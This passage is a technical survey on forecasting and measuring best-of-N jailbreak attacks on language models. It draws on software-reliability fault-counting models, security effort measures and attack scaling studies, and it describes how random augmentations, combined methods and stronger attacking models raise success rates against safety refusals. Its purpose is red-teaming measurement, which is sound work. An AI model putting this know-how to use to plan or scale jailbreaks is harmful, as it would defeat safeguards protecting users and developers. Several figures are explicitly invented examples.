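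Some requests may also be impossible to break, for example because a filter always blocks them. Feng and colleagues give a version of their formula in which a share π of requests has a p of zero, so ASR levels off at 1 − π. If 10% of requests were unbreakable, ASR could never exceed 90%, even if the fitted curve rose higher. After 100 attempts, a tester can't tell an unbreakable request from one with a p of 1 in 20,000.

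Changing the requests can also invalidate the forecast. Feng and colleagues warn that α and β describe one set of requests under one attack and one judge, and may change if any of these changes. When they fitted SABER to a random 80 of their 159 requests, the average error rose only from 1.7 to 2.1 points, and with 40 requests it was 2.9, but these random subsets contained the same kinds of request as the full set. Jones and colleagues assume that the queries in testing and in deployment come from the same source.

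A judge's false alarms inflate the ASR more at the forecast N than in the test. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the first invented set would appear to have an ASR of 76% at 100 attempts instead of 74%, which a tester might not notice. At 1,000 attempts, it would appear to be 96% instead of 89%. So when a forecast is lower than the ASR measured in a long test run, the error may be in the measurement. This could account for some of SABER's low forecasts, because Feng and colleagues used automatic judges to get the values they treated as correct. Rescoring the log with a better judge may not fix the problem. As Nguyen and colleagues note, if sampling stops when one judge reports a success, the next judge can score only the answers collected up to that point.

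All the best-of-N methods also need attempts that are truly separate. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that 100 attempts in one of their own tests were effectively one attempt repeated, because neither the prompt nor the sampling varied. They recommend counting the distinct answers to each request before calculating anything, while allowing for filters that return the same refusal every time.

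None of these forecasts covers an attacker who learns from refusals. Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude such attacks because their method assumes that p stays fixed across attempts. Jones and colleagues tested only attackers who write their queries in advance. If each refusal helps the attacker write a better request, p rises during the attack, and a forecast based on independent attempts will be too low.

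## Fitting fault-counting models to faults with different rates

Software engineers used fault-counting models to forecast the results of longer tests decades before best-of-N attacks existed. The oldest models assume that every fault is equally easy to find, so they cannot describe a language model that fails on one request once in five attempts and on another once in 20,000. Later models can handle failure probabilities because they give each fault its own rate, and their central formula is the same as the success curve's. But they do not reliably estimate the total number of faults.

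### When every fault has the same rate

Jelinski and Moranda's 1972 model has two unknowns: the number of faults in the program at the start, F, and the rate λ at which each one causes failures. A repair removes the fault behind each failure, so after i repairs the program fails at a rate of (F − i)λ. The failure rate falls in equal steps and reaches zero after F repairs. A fault stays hidden for a testing time t with probability e^(−λt), so the expected number of faults found by then is:

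M(t) = F × (1 − e^(−λt))

Testers usually estimate F and λ by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed failure times most probable. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, tried this on failure records that John Musa of Bell Labs had collected from real systems. On one system, the estimate of F was infinite for the first 150 failures. The estimate is infinite when the gaps between failures show no tendency to lengthen, which can happen by chance even in data simulated from the model itself.

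More often, the estimate was barely higher than the number of faults already found. On another of Musa's systems, the two numbers were equal from the 25th failure onwards. After each repair from then on, the model therefore estimated that no faults remained, and the program then failed again. In almost every data set, the program turned out to be less reliable than the model predicted.

In this model, a graph of the failure rate against the number of repairs is a straight line that slopes down to zero at F. The data cover only the left-hand part of the line. They fix its starting height fairly well, but a small error in its slope changes the estimate of F a lot. Littlewood and Sofer got better predictions on every data set they tried by averaging over plausible starting heights and slopes instead of picking the single most likely pair. They point out that the uncertain slope explains why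 estimates of F are poor but not why they are usually too low.

Unequal rates can explain the direction of the error. Littlewood (1981), in *Stochastic Reliability-Growth*, challenged the assumption that all faults contribute equally to the failure rate. In his alternative model, the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so early repairs improve the program more than later ones. The graph drops steeply at first and then flattens out, so a straight line through the steep part reaches zero much too soon.

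In the Jelinski–Moranda model, the failure rate stays constant between repairs, however long the program runs without failing. But in Littlewood's model, each hour without a failure is further evidence that the remaining faults have low rates. Likewise, a request that has withstood many attempts is likely to have a small p, as discussed earlier.

### One formula for many models

Miller (1985), in *Exponential Order Statistic Models of Software Reliability Growth*, showed that a single formula covers most of the well-known models. Give each fault i its own rate λ_i, and suppose that a repair removes it the first time it causes a failure. The expected number of faults found by time t is the sum, over all the faults, of the chance that each has appeared:

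M(t) = Σ_i (1 − e^(−λ_i × t))

With equal rates, this is the Jelinski–Moranda formula. Other models follow from other assumptions about how the rates vary.

**Gamma-distributed rates.** In the usual form of Littlewood's model, each rate is a random draw from a gamma distribution, whose density is proportional to λ^(α − 1) × e^(−βλ). Averaging e^(−λt) over this distribution gives (β/(β + t))^α, so:

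M(t) = F × (1 − (1 + t/β)^(−α))

If α and β grow in a fixed ratio, the rates cluster around α/β and the model approaches the equal-rate model. If α is small, a few faults have high rates and most have rates close to zero. A fault not found by time t has an expected rate of α/(β + t), which falls as testing continues.

**The logarithmic model.** Now let α shrink towards zero while F grows, keeping their product equal to a constant, c. For small α, (1 + t/β)^(−α) is almost 1 − α × ln(1 + t/β), so the gamma formula becomes:

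M(t) = c × ln(1 + t/β)

Musa and Okumoto proposed this model, and Barendregt and van Pul derive it from Littlewood's by the same limit. The logarithm grows without bound, so the model implies an unlimited number of faults, although any finite test finds only finitely many.

**The power law.** Suppose instead that the density of faults at rate λ is C × λ^(−b − 1), with b between 0 and 1. The sum becomes the integral of (1 − e^(−λt)) × C × λ^(−b − 1) over all rates. Substituting u = λt brings t^b outside the integral and leaves a constant:

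M(t) = C × Γ(1 − b)/b × t^b

This power law also implies an unlimited number of faults. It differs from the power law for the unbroken share, which falls towards zero as a power of N. The gamma model gives a falling power law of that kind when t is large, because the expected number of faults still hidden is F × (1 + t/β)^(−α), which is then roughly a constant times t^(−α).

Miller allows an infinite number of faults in a finite program to be either a description of reality or a convenient approximation to a large finite number. The choice matters less than how the fault rates are distributed near zero. In the logarithmic model, each tenfold reduction in a small rate threshold adds about 2.3c faults, however low the threshold already is.

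### Evidence that fault rates differ

A development team normally debugs a program only once, so it sees each fault appear once and can't measure the fault's rate. Researchers at Boeing, working for NASA, measured these rates by debugging the same program repeatedly. They asked programmers to write programs to a fixed specification, fed each program random inputs, and compared its output with that of an older program that had been in use for some time. They repaired each fault when it appeared and continued until they reached a stopping point. Then they put all the faults back and started again with new random inputs. Nagel and Skrivan (1982), in *Software reliability*, reported that the rates of individual faults varied so widely that many popular reliability models could not be right.

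Nagel, Scholz and Skrivan (1984), in *Software Reliability*, extended the work from six programs to twelve, with 50 debugging runs for each. They found 15 faults in D3, a program written in assembly language by a programmer with more than 20 years' experience. The most frequent fault caused a failure in 47% of executions. Each of the three rarest appeared in only one of the 50 runs, giving an estimated rate of about one failure in 250,000 executions. The highest rate was more than 100,000 times the lowest.

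Putting these 15 estimates into the discrete version of Miller's formula, the sum of 1 − (1 − p)^t, gives the number of faults that one debugging run should find:

| Executions | Expected number of D3's 15 faults found |
|---|---|
| 10 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 |
| 10,000 | 9.1 |
| 100,000 | 12.2 |

Each tenfold increase in testing finds two or three more faults, close to what the logarithmic model predicts. Three faults appeared in only one of the 50 runs each, so the runs may well have missed others, and the true total could be more than 15.

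In both studies, the logarithm of the failure rate fell almost linearly with the number of repairs. Each repair divided the failure rate by a similar factor, whereas in Jelinski and Moranda's model each repair subtracts the same amount. *An experiment in software reliability*, a later NASA study of radar-tracking software, found roughly the same pattern and, again, large differences between the rates of individual faults. Miller shows that the logarithmic model behaves almost the same as one where each fault is rarer than the last by a fixed factor, and suggests that this is why the logarithmic model so often fits real data.

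Large commercial systems contain even rarer faults. Adams, an IBM researcher, studied how often individual faults caused trouble in the company's software. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite his finding that about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution. Only the combined running time of many machines could reveal a rate that low. Adams also reported his colleague Phillips's observation that the relative number of faults at each rate was proportional to an inverse power of the rate, which is what the power-law model assumes.

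Littlewood and Strigini give an example of how such rates affect testing. Testers of a command and control system had seen 40 failures after 6,380 units of running time and 130 after 74,364. Between those points, the estimated average time to the next failure rose from 289 units to 1,054. Almost 12 times as much testing made the program only 3.7 times as reliable by this measure. If the faults had had equal rates, reliability would have improved exponentially with testing time. Here, the number of failures grew roughly as the 0.48 power of testing time, based on those two points alone.

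### Best-of-N data in the same form

To apply the formula to a best-of-N test, put a request in place of a fault, attempts in place of testing time and the request's first success in place of the fault's first appearance. If the test has R requests, the expected number broken within N attempts is the sum of their separate chances of breaking:

Σ_i (1 − (1 − p_i)^N) = R × ASR@N

Miller's appendix gives this sum as the version of his model for programs that run in separate trials. It also matches the continuous version exactly, because (1 − p)^N equals e^(−λN) if λ = −ln(1 − p), which is almost equal to p when p is small. A success curve is therefore a fault-discovery curve divided by the number of requests. In the study by Hughes and colleagues, the curve for Claude 3.5 Sonnet corresponds to about 66 of the 159 requests broken at 100 attempts, 100 at 1,000 and 124 at 10,000. A count of "124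 flaws" from that test is one point on the curve and is incomplete without N.

A test that stops at each request's first success produces the same kind of record as a debugging run, with one discovery time for each request that breaks. A test that continues past the first success gives more information because it measures each p directly, as the Boeing researchers did by starting again. The tester can still calculate a typical discovery time from this fuller record. If k of M stored attempts succeeded and the attempts are put in random order, the first success comes at position (M + 1)/(k + 1) on average, a measure that Zhang and colleagues use. For three successes in 100 attempts, the average position is 25.25.

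The distributions that researchers have fitted to p are also closely related to those in the older models. SABER's beta distribution has the same role as Littlewood's gamma distribution, but for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, the values in the first invented test set, the gamma formula gives an unbroken share of 27% after 100 attempts, and the beta formula gives 26%. Biroli's log-normal distribution also fits the general formula, which allows any spread of rates.

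The one real difference is that a best-of-N tester knows R, which the number of broken requests can never exceed, whereas a software tester does not know F. In the test on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the only uncertainty about the final count is how many of the 35 requests still unbroken at 10,000 attempts would ever break. But the 159 requests in that test are a sample of the harmful requests people could make, which have no obvious limit. A developer who wants to know how many breakable requests exist in all therefore faces the same problem as the software tester.

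### Three totals from one test

The next comparison is a separate calculation, chosen to show how little a test can reveal about the total. Take a logarithmic model with unlimited faults and a gamma model with exactly 424:

- Logarithmic: M(t) = 20 × ln(1 + t/10)
- Gamma: M(t) = 424 × (1 − (1 + t/10)^(−0.05))

The third column of the table uses an equal-rate model, with F and λ chosen to match the logarithmic curve at t = 50 and t = 100. This gives about 54 faults, each with a rate of 0.022.

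| Testing time | Logarithmic, unlimited faults | Gamma, 424 faults | Equal rates, 54 faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.9 | 14.4 | 10.6 |
| 20 | 22.0 | 22.7 | 19.0 |
| 50 | 35.8 | 36.3 | 35.8 |
| 100 | 48.0 | 47.9 | 48.0 |
| 1,000 | 92.3 | 87.4 | 54.2 |
| 10,000 | 138.2 | 123.8 | 54.2 |

Up to t = 100, the logarithmic and gamma curves never differ by more than 0.7 of a fault. The number of faults found by then would vary by chance by about seven in either direction from one run to another, so no statistical test on a single run that stopped there could distinguish the curves. Even at t = 10,000, the gap of 14 faults is only slightly larger than the chance variation.

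The equal-rate curve fits less well early on, but its largest error is between three and four faults, so a single run might not rule it out. Depending on the model, a tester who had found 48 faults could report that about six were left, or 376, or an unlimited number. If the rates differed as in the logarithmic or gamma model, the estimate of six would be the most misleading, because ten times as much testing would find about 40 more faults.

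The total of 424 would not be much use even if it were correct, because finding half of those faults would take about 10 million units of testing time and finding 90% would take about 10^21.

Fitting software won't necessarily warn the tester about any of this. Barendregt and van Pul constructed a data set for which the likelihood under Littlewood's model has two peaks. The higher peak is at equal rates with no faults left to find, and the lower one is at a larger total number of faults. A program that climbs from its starting guess to the nearest peak could report either.

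### What Miller proved

Miller's theorems on models that testers cannot tell apart concern two kinds of model. In the first, the program starts with a fixed but unknown number of faults, and the times at which they appear are drawn independently from some distribution. In the second, the times follow the same distribution, but the number of faults is random and follows a Poisson distribution, the usual one for counts of independent rare events. This is a different pair from the logarithmic and gamma models.

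Suppose a tester has seen n faults by time s. Given n, both models treat the times of those faults as independent draws from the same distribution cut off at s, so the times don't help the tester choose between the models. That leaves only n, and the tester cannot tell from a single count whether the total number of faults was fixed or random with an unknown average. This remains true when the tester decides when to stop based on the failures seen so far.

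One debugging run therefore cannot distinguish the Jelinski–Moranda model from its Poisson counterpart, which Goel and Okumoto published in 1979. The proof requires that the tester knows nothing in advance about the total number of faults or its average. Outside knowledge, such as an upper limit on the number of faults, can distinguish the models. Many independent repetitions can too, if each includes writing the program from scratch as well as debugging it.

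None of these theorems proves that a tester cannot distinguish a finite total from an infinite one. Miller argues that because the gamma model turns smoothly into the logarithmic model as α approaches zero, there is "no sharp demarcation" between them for data from a test of finite length. The 424-fault example illustrates this numerically for one choice of values. With a larger α or a much longer test, the two kinds of model can become distinguishable.

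Miller warns that the fixed and Poisson versions have different likelihood formulas and may give different predictions, even though no test of fit could show that either fits better.

### Counting above a stated rate

The gamma and logarithmic models disagree about the total because they disagree about extremely rare faults, which the test had almost no chance of finding. They agree much better about faults that the test could have found. This table gives the expected number of faults with rates above various thresholds, including those already found:

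| Rate threshold (failures per unit of time) | Logarithmic model | Gamma model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 18 | 19 |
| 0.01 | 36 | 38 |
| 0.001 | 81 | 78 |
| 0.0001 | 127 | 116 |
| 0.000001 | 219 | 179 |
| None | unlimited | 424 |

A fault count is meaningful only with a threshold of this kind. After a test of length 100, both models support the claim that the program has about 18 faults that each cause at least three failures per 100 units of testing. The claim that it has 424 faults depends almost entirely on the choice of model.

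The length of the test determines how low the threshold can reasonably go. A fault with rate λ has a 5% chance of remaining undetected after time 3/λ, by the same arithmetic as the 3/n rule for clean attempts. After t = 100, the test will have found 95% of the faults with a rate of 0.03 and a larger share of those with higher rates, but only 63% of those with a rate of 0.01 and 10% of those with a rate of 0.001. At still lower rates, the estimated count comes mostly from the assumed distribution of rates.

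For a best-of-N test, the equivalent is the number of requests whose p exceeds a stated value, such as 1 in 1,000, under a stated way of making attempts and a stated judge. A test that makes 3,000 attempts at every request would break 95% of the requests at that threshold, but some of the requests it breaks will have a lower p. For example, a request with a p of 1 in 10,000 has a 26% chance of breaking within 3,000 attempts. The tester should therefore not use the number of broken requests as the count above the threshold. It is better to estimate each p from repeated attempts, or to fit a distribution and calculate the count from it.

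A threshold settles the question about the hypothetical models A and B. Model A always failed on 20 of its 100 requests, and model B had a p of 20% on each request. A third model, with a p of only 0.02% on each request, had the same eventual count as B.

| Requests with p above | Model A | Model B | p of 0.02% on every request |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | 20 | 100 | 0 |
| 0.01% | 20 | 100 | 100 |

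Only the 1% row separates all three models; each of the others leaves two tied. A tester who kept adding rows would end up with the full distribution of p. Miller shows that this distribution and the curve M(t) determine each other, so a complete set of counts contains the same information as a complete success curve. A count at a single threshold gives one point of the distribution, just as ASR at a single N gives one point of the curve.

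### Independence

The formula makes two independence assumptions, which matter to different degrees. The first is that, for a given fault or request, each attempt is independent of the others and has the same chance of success. Miller notes that this fails when a program's inputs change in a non-random way or depend on earlier inputs. For language models, it holds best when every attempt starts a new conversation and draws a new augmentation.

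The formula assumes that faults do not affect each other. In NASA experiments that Miller describes, a program containing two faults sometimes failed more often than the faults' separate rates could explain. This is less of a concern for requests, because a tester sends them separately. The expected number broken is the sum of each request's chance of being broken, whether or not the requests are independent.

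Dependence between requests affects the error bars. If a tester draws 100 augmentations and uses the same 100 on every request, one that happens to work well against the model may cause failures on many requests at once, and a second test with other augmentations could give a very different count. Drawing fresh augmentations for each request avoids this. Similar requests also affect the error bars when the tester generalizes to new requests, because ten rewordings of one request provide less evidence than ten unrelated requests. A bootstrap that resamples each group of rewordings as a unit accounts for this.

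Miller's results also offer a check that doesn't assume a particular distribution. If every p stays constant, the expected number of newly broken requests must fall with each attempt, because the easiest requests tend to break first. A clear rise partway through a test, beyond what chance would produce, means that something changed. For example, the attacker may have learned from refusals, or the provider may have updated the model. The tester has to keep the attempts in their original order for this check, because averaging over all possible orders always produces a success curve that rises more and more slowly, which hides the change.

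### Stable conditions

A fault's rate depends on the inputs the program receives. Nagel and colleagues tested this by rerunning two of their earlier programs with a very different distribution of inputs. In one program, a fault that had caused failures in about 1% of executions never appeared in 50 new runs, while another became more than five times as frequent. In the second program, one fault's rate fell from 8.1% to 1.3%.

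The overall failure rate after a given number of repairs changed less, because some faults had become rarer and others more common. Best-of-N results may behave the same way. Two kinds of augmentation could give similar success curves while succeeding on different requests, so a similar curve after a change in the attack would not show that each request's rate had stayed the same.

Littlewood and Strigini warned that engineers could not test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another, and did not know how to measure how demanding an environment was. The warning also applies to thresholds, so a statement that 40 requests have a p above 1 in 1,000 is true only for the augmentations, system prompt, model version and judge used in the test.

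### Removal on discovery

In the software models, a repair follows every failure, so a falling rate of new discoveries means that the software is improving. In a best-of-N test, nobody repairs the model. The tester just stops sending a request once it has succeeded, or ignores its later successes. The discovery curve has the same shape in both cases, but the language model has not become safer, and it would fail as often as it did at the start if the tester sent all the requests again.

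Testers therefore can't judge a language model's reliability from the end of its success curve. In the evenly spread set of requests, one that has withstood 98 attempts has only a 1% chance of breaking on the next. In a program whose discovered faults had all been repaired, a rate that low would suggest that the whole product was reliable. But the language model's faults have not been repaired, so the average p over all the requests is still 50%.

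The software models also assume that the tester knows which fault caused each failure. A debugger can find the incorrect line, and the Boeing researchers could recognize the same fault when it recurred in another run. A harmful answer does not point to a line of code, so the tester has to decide which failures to count as the same fault, and that decision changes both the number of faults and their estimated rates.

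Suppose that 40 requests each have a p of 0.5%. If each is a separate fault, there are 40 rare faults, and none has a rate above 1%. If all 40 fail because of one weakness, there is a single fault, and one pass through the 40 requests will reveal it 18% of the time. A threshold of 1% would exclude every one of the 40 and include the one. For this reason, a threshold should say whether it applies to requests or to faults, and if to faults, how the tester grouped the failures and what counts as one trial. (Repairs that fail or create new faults raise further problems, which the basic models ignore.)

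### Reliability assessment for language models

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies the older theory to language models without trying to count faults. It defines reliability as the probability that a model will complete a stated number of future tasks without a failure. The tasks are drawn from an operational profile, the distribution of inputs the model receives in use. The paper divides the tasks into domains, such as law and coding, and the domains into smaller areas, such as Python and C++ coding. Results in one area affect the estimates for related areas, and the operational profile determines each area's weight in the overall estimate.

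Their method is Bayesian, so it combines the test results with a prior, a distribution that expresses what the assessor believed before the test. Assessors may disagree about the prior, so the researchers use a set of priors and report the resulting range of answers. A wide range means that the conclusion depends more on the assessor's assumptions than on the data. A similar approach would suit the 424-fault example, where the tester could report the range of totals that fit the data instead of the single best one.

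They argue that predicting a long run of tasks requires knowing how uncertain the estimated failure probability is, as well as the estimate itself. If the failure probability is known to be 0.1%, the chance of completing 1,000 tasks without a failure is 37%. If it is equally likely to be 0.01% or 0.19%, its average is still 0.1%, but the chance of completing all 1,000 tasks rises to 53%, for the same reason as with a mixed set of requests.

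Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues restrict the method to tasks that each start in a new session with no memory of earlier ones. Long conversations, and agents that use tools and remember earlier steps, break the assumption of independent trials, and the researchers say these cases need fundamentally different models. They also distinguish reliability from security, which assumes someone is trying to cause a failure. A best-of-N attacker chooses the request and how many times to send it, so a model can be highly reliable for its ordinary users and still fail within a few hundred attempts at a request those users almost never make.

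## Measuring effort when attackers differ

An attacker does not draw requests from a fixed operational profile, and may abandon a method that isn't working or invent a new one. Hours of operation are the wrong horizontal axis for measuring resistance to an attacker, because a system can run for years without a breach if nobody attacks it.

### Effort in place of time

Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed putting the attacker's effort on that axis. Official security ratings at the time graded computer systems by their built-in safeguards, but a higher grade did not guarantee fewer breaches. The researchers wanted to measure how well a system resists attack, and they treated a breach as the equivalent of a failure. They defined effort to include money, elapsed time, and the attacker's experience and ability. Effort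 can also be instantaneous, as with a bribe, whose chance of success depends on its size.

Let E be the effort an attacker spends before the next breach. The security function is the probability that the system withstands effort e:

R(e) = P(E > e)

If f(e) is the probability density of E, the hazard rate is h(e) = f(e)/R(e). It measures the risk of a breach per further unit of effort, given that the system has withstood effort e. When effort is counted in attempts, R is the unbroken share and the success curve is 1 − R. A single request with a fixed p has a constant hazard, which gives the exponential decay described earlier.

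An owner who wants to forecast breaches per year also needs to know how much effort attackers will spend per year. Littlewood and colleagues left that out because they thought it more natural to describe a system by its resistance to a given effort than by an average over all the efforts attackers might make.

They did not know whether the hazard rises or falls as effort grows. Attackers who try their best ideas first will find success less likely as they go on, while attackers who learn from failure will find it more likely. The two tendencies might cancel out. In one of their examples, an attacker guesses passwords at random without repeating any. If there are 100 possible passwords, the 99th guess has a 50% chance of success after 98 wrong ones. In the evenly spread set of requests, the chance after 98 failures is only 1%. So 98 failures can mean that success is near or far off, depending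 on what the attacker learns from them.

They also asked whether unlimited effort always leads to a breach, or whether R(e) levels off above zero. Another of their questions was how to combine several attackers. The simplest formula treats them as independent and equally skilled:

R(e₁, …, eₙ) = exp(−λ(e₁ + … + eₙ))

Under this formula, many small attacks are as dangerous as one large attack with the same total effort. Littlewood and colleagues doubted that this was reasonable, and it usually isn't for attackers who learn. But it fits a best-of-N attack on a single request well. If every attempt is a fresh random draw, 100 people who make 100 attempts each are together as likely to succeed at least once as one person who makes 10,000, and a limit on attempts per account would not change that.

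### The student attackers

*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment to test whether effort can be measured in practice. Students attacked a working computer network at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden. The network had 22 workstations, a shared server and ordinary users. Thirteen students, most in the final year of a computer engineering degree, took part over seven weeks. They filled in forms about their background, the time they spent on each attack and what they gained from it, while the system logged their commands.

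The network was easy to break into. All nine students who tried the same well-known method succeeded, and seven of them then took control of the whole system. Several then lost interest. The students submitted 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, but these totals mean little because some students reported two linked steps as one breach and others as two. Software testers face the same difficulty when they decide which failures belong to one fault.

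Olovsson and colleagues could not combine the components of effort into one number. In one attack, a password-guessing program ran for about 24 hours on all 22 workstations and found seven passwords. That attack took about one day of elapsed time and 528 hours of machine time, and the student's own working time was a separate measure. Other attacks did nothing until an ordinary user triggered them, so the outcome depended partly on people who were not attacking. Some students left planning time out of the hours they reported. The researchers had picked students with similar experience to keep skill roughly constant, but their skill still varied, and the researchers saw no clear way to quantify the difference.

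The group described this and a second experiment in *Towards operational measures of computer security* (1995). Two of its members, Jonsson and Olovsson, then used the data to build a model. *A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (1997) divides an attack into a learning phase, a standard phase in which attackers use known methods, and an innovative phase in which they have to invent new ones. Breaches were most likely in the standard phase, and the times between them followed an exponential distribution, which would allow engineers to apply ordinary reliability methods to that phase. *A Quantitative Approach to Computer Security from a Dependability Perspective* is more cautious, calling an exponential distribution "not improbable". When there are few breaches, passing a statistical test of fit is weak evidence for an exponential distribution,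 since other distributions might pass too.

A best-of-N test resembles the standard phase, because the program repeats a method the tester already has. The resulting curve gives no information about how long an attacker would take to invent a better method.

*Quantified Security is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveyed 90 papers and found little solid evidence that numerical measures of security represent how secure systems are in operation. Many of the methods borrowed assumptions from other fields, including reliability theory, and researchers had rarely checked them against data.

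Littlewood and colleagues had anticipated some of this. They called their work tentative, asked for experiments, and advised starting with systems of modest security, where researchers could observe enough breaches to study. Testers can breach language models often enough to check a forecast from 100 attempts against the results of 10,000. This check answers Verendel's concern about whether a curve describes a particular attack, but it does not show that real attackers use that attack or persist for that long. To find out, a developer would have to compare test results with records of real attempts to misuse the model.

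### Attempts, computation, money and hours

Attempts are the easiest unit to count, but they can differ greatly in cost. Suppose two attacks on a model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) each succeed on half of a set of requests. In the first, a program makes 1,000 short attempts per request. In the second, a skilled person writes 20 long ones. The figures below are invented, with a price of $5 per million tokens and wages of $50 an hour:

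| Effort per request | Automated attack | Handwritten attack |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 1,000 | 20 |
| Tokens read and written | 500,000 | 100,000 |
| Computation (operations) | 7 × 10^16 | 1.4 × 10^16 |
| Price of the tokens | $2.50 | $0.50 |
| Working time | 6 minutes | 3 hours |
| Total cost with wages | $7.50 | $150.50 |

The handwritten attack needs less effort by every measure except the last two. Which attack is the greater threat depends on whether the attacker is short of skilled time or model access.

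The computation row uses a standard approximation, which *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks* (2024) applies to attacks:

operations ≈ 2 × number of tokens × number of parameters

The operations are floating-point operations, or FLOPs, the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. The paper's total covers every model involved in the attack, including the judge. Some attacks also calculate how to change a request by working backwards through the model. The paper estimates that this backward pass takes twice as many FLOPs as the forward pass, so a step with both takes about three times as many as only reading the same text.

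The same paper points out a weakness in this unit. A table of ready-made attacks that work immediately would count as zero FLOPs, because someone else did the computation earlier. The paper argues that developers will probably patch such attacks in newer models, which limits their value. Until they do, an attacker can copy one with almost no effort. In the invented example, publishing the handwritten attack would cut the next attacker's working time from three hours to a few minutes. Testers should therefore report preparation separately from the effort spent on each request. An axis of attempts, for instance, leaves out the training of ADV-LLM, the attacking language model in the crossing-curves example.

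Computation is also hard to calculate for a commercial model if the developer does not publish its size, so money is a more practical measure. Hughes and colleagues report that their attack on GPT-4o, with a limit of 100 attempts, cost $9 and had a success rate of about 50%. Dollar figures go out of date when prices change, so the log should also record the token counts.

The number of operations an attacker uses is easier to interpret alongside the amount of computation the defender has used. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* compares the computation available to attackers and defenders, but mainly for models that classify text, so its results may not apply to chatbots that refuse requests.

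### Four kinds of attack on one axis

*Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* (Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran, 2026) uses FLOPs to compare four kinds of attack on models of several families and sizes. The first adjusts a prompt by mathematical optimization, the second has a language model refine its own prompts, the third samples many candidates and selects among them, and the fourth evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on natural selection.

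They fitted a saturating exponential to the success of each attack as computation increased. A simple curve of this type is:

S(C) = L × (1 − e^(−C/c))

Here C is the computation spent, L is the ceiling that success approaches, and c sets how quickly it does so. An attack reaches half its ceiling when C is about 0.69c. Prompting methods generally achieved the most for a given amount of computation. When Wang and colleagues started prompting and optimization methods from the same point, prompting improved the attack more effectively. They also found that requests for misinformation were typically easier to break than other requests.

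The ceiling L may be too low, because the formula has the same form as the equal-rate fault-counting model, which tends to level off too early when faults differ. The earlier results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet show how this could happen in a best-of-N test. A saturating exponential through the success rates at 100 and 1,000 attempts, 41.2% and 62.7%, has a ceiling of 62.7%, but the measured rate at 10,000 attempts was 78.0%. The curve is also too low at 50 attempts, where it gives 26% and the measured rate was 33.5%. Wang and colleagues measured an attack success score over a range of computation, and their curves may really have this shape. But a good fit within the tested range does not show that more computation beyond it would fail to raise the score.

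### The gap between attacker and target

Comparing attacks by the computation they use does not account for the attacker's skill, which is why the attempt to measure effort at Chalmers failed. When the attacker is itself a language model, researchers can at least measure its general ability. *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025) did this for more than 500 pairs of attacking and target models. The attackers imitated human red-teamers, people who attack a system to test it. The study compared the models' abilities using scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning.

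Success followed an S-shaped curve in the capability gap, the attacker's ability minus the target's. It was high when the attacker was much more capable and dropped sharply once the target was ahead. A stronger method of attack shifted the curve. A logistic function shows how the two effects combine:

success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−(k × gap + s)))

In this formula, k sets how steep the curve is and s represents the strength of the method. Take k = 2, and let s be 0 for a weaker method and 1 for a stronger one (again, invented values):

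| Capability gap | Weaker method | Stronger method |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 12% | 27% |
| 0 | 50% | 73% |
| 1 | 88% | 95% |

Here the better method is worth as much to the attacker as half a unit of capability.

If this relation holds, a test result can go out of date even if nobody changes the target, because attackers will get access to more capable models. And if a developer always tests with the same attacking model, each new target could appear safer than the last only because it is further ahead of that attacker in capability.

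The gap cannot explain everything, since two equally capable targets may have had very different safety training. It also matters less for attacks that need no intelligence. The program that Hughes and colleagues used to change letters at random doesn't understand the request, yet it succeeded on 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The relation describes attackers that write persuasive text, so testers shouldn't use it to conclude that a very capable model is safe from random changes.

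### One curve for each attack

Even an attack that relies only on random changes can have different success curves on the same model, depending on whether the requests are written, spoken or shown as pictures. On GPT-4o, Hughes and colleagues succeeded on 87% of their requests with 7,200 attempts in writing, but only 56% with pictures. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, speech was the most successful form at 59%, about 10 points more than writing, while pictures reached 25%. A tester who had tried only pictures would have greatly overestimated how well both models resist the attack.

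Combining methods can make a larger difference. When Hughes and colleagues combined random changes with another known method, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274. (They call this a 28-fold improvement, but the two numbers give about 22.) At N = 274, the combined attack therefore succeeds on 74% of requests, while the plain attack would succeed on about 51%, by interpolation. Computation may fall by less than the number of attempts does. If each combined attempt used ten times as many tokens, computation would fall only about twofold.

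A different attack can also change the shape of the curve, as the strong attacks did in Halder and colleagues' experiments. A forecast fitted to a weak attack could then be badly wrong for a strong one, even after its height is adjusted.

A curve for a fixed random attack therefore limits the best attacker's success only from below. Write S_a(e) for the success rate of attack a with effort e. An attacker who can choose among many attacks will use the one that works best at that effort:

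S_best(e) = max over a of S_a(e) ≥ S_a(e) for every attack tested

Testing another attack can raise the highest measured curve but cannot lower it. No finite list of tests can produce an upper limit on S_best, because the attacker may use an attack that is not on the list. A tester can state an upper limit only for a restricted attacker, for example one who uses only a specified set of random changes and makes at most 10,000 attempts.

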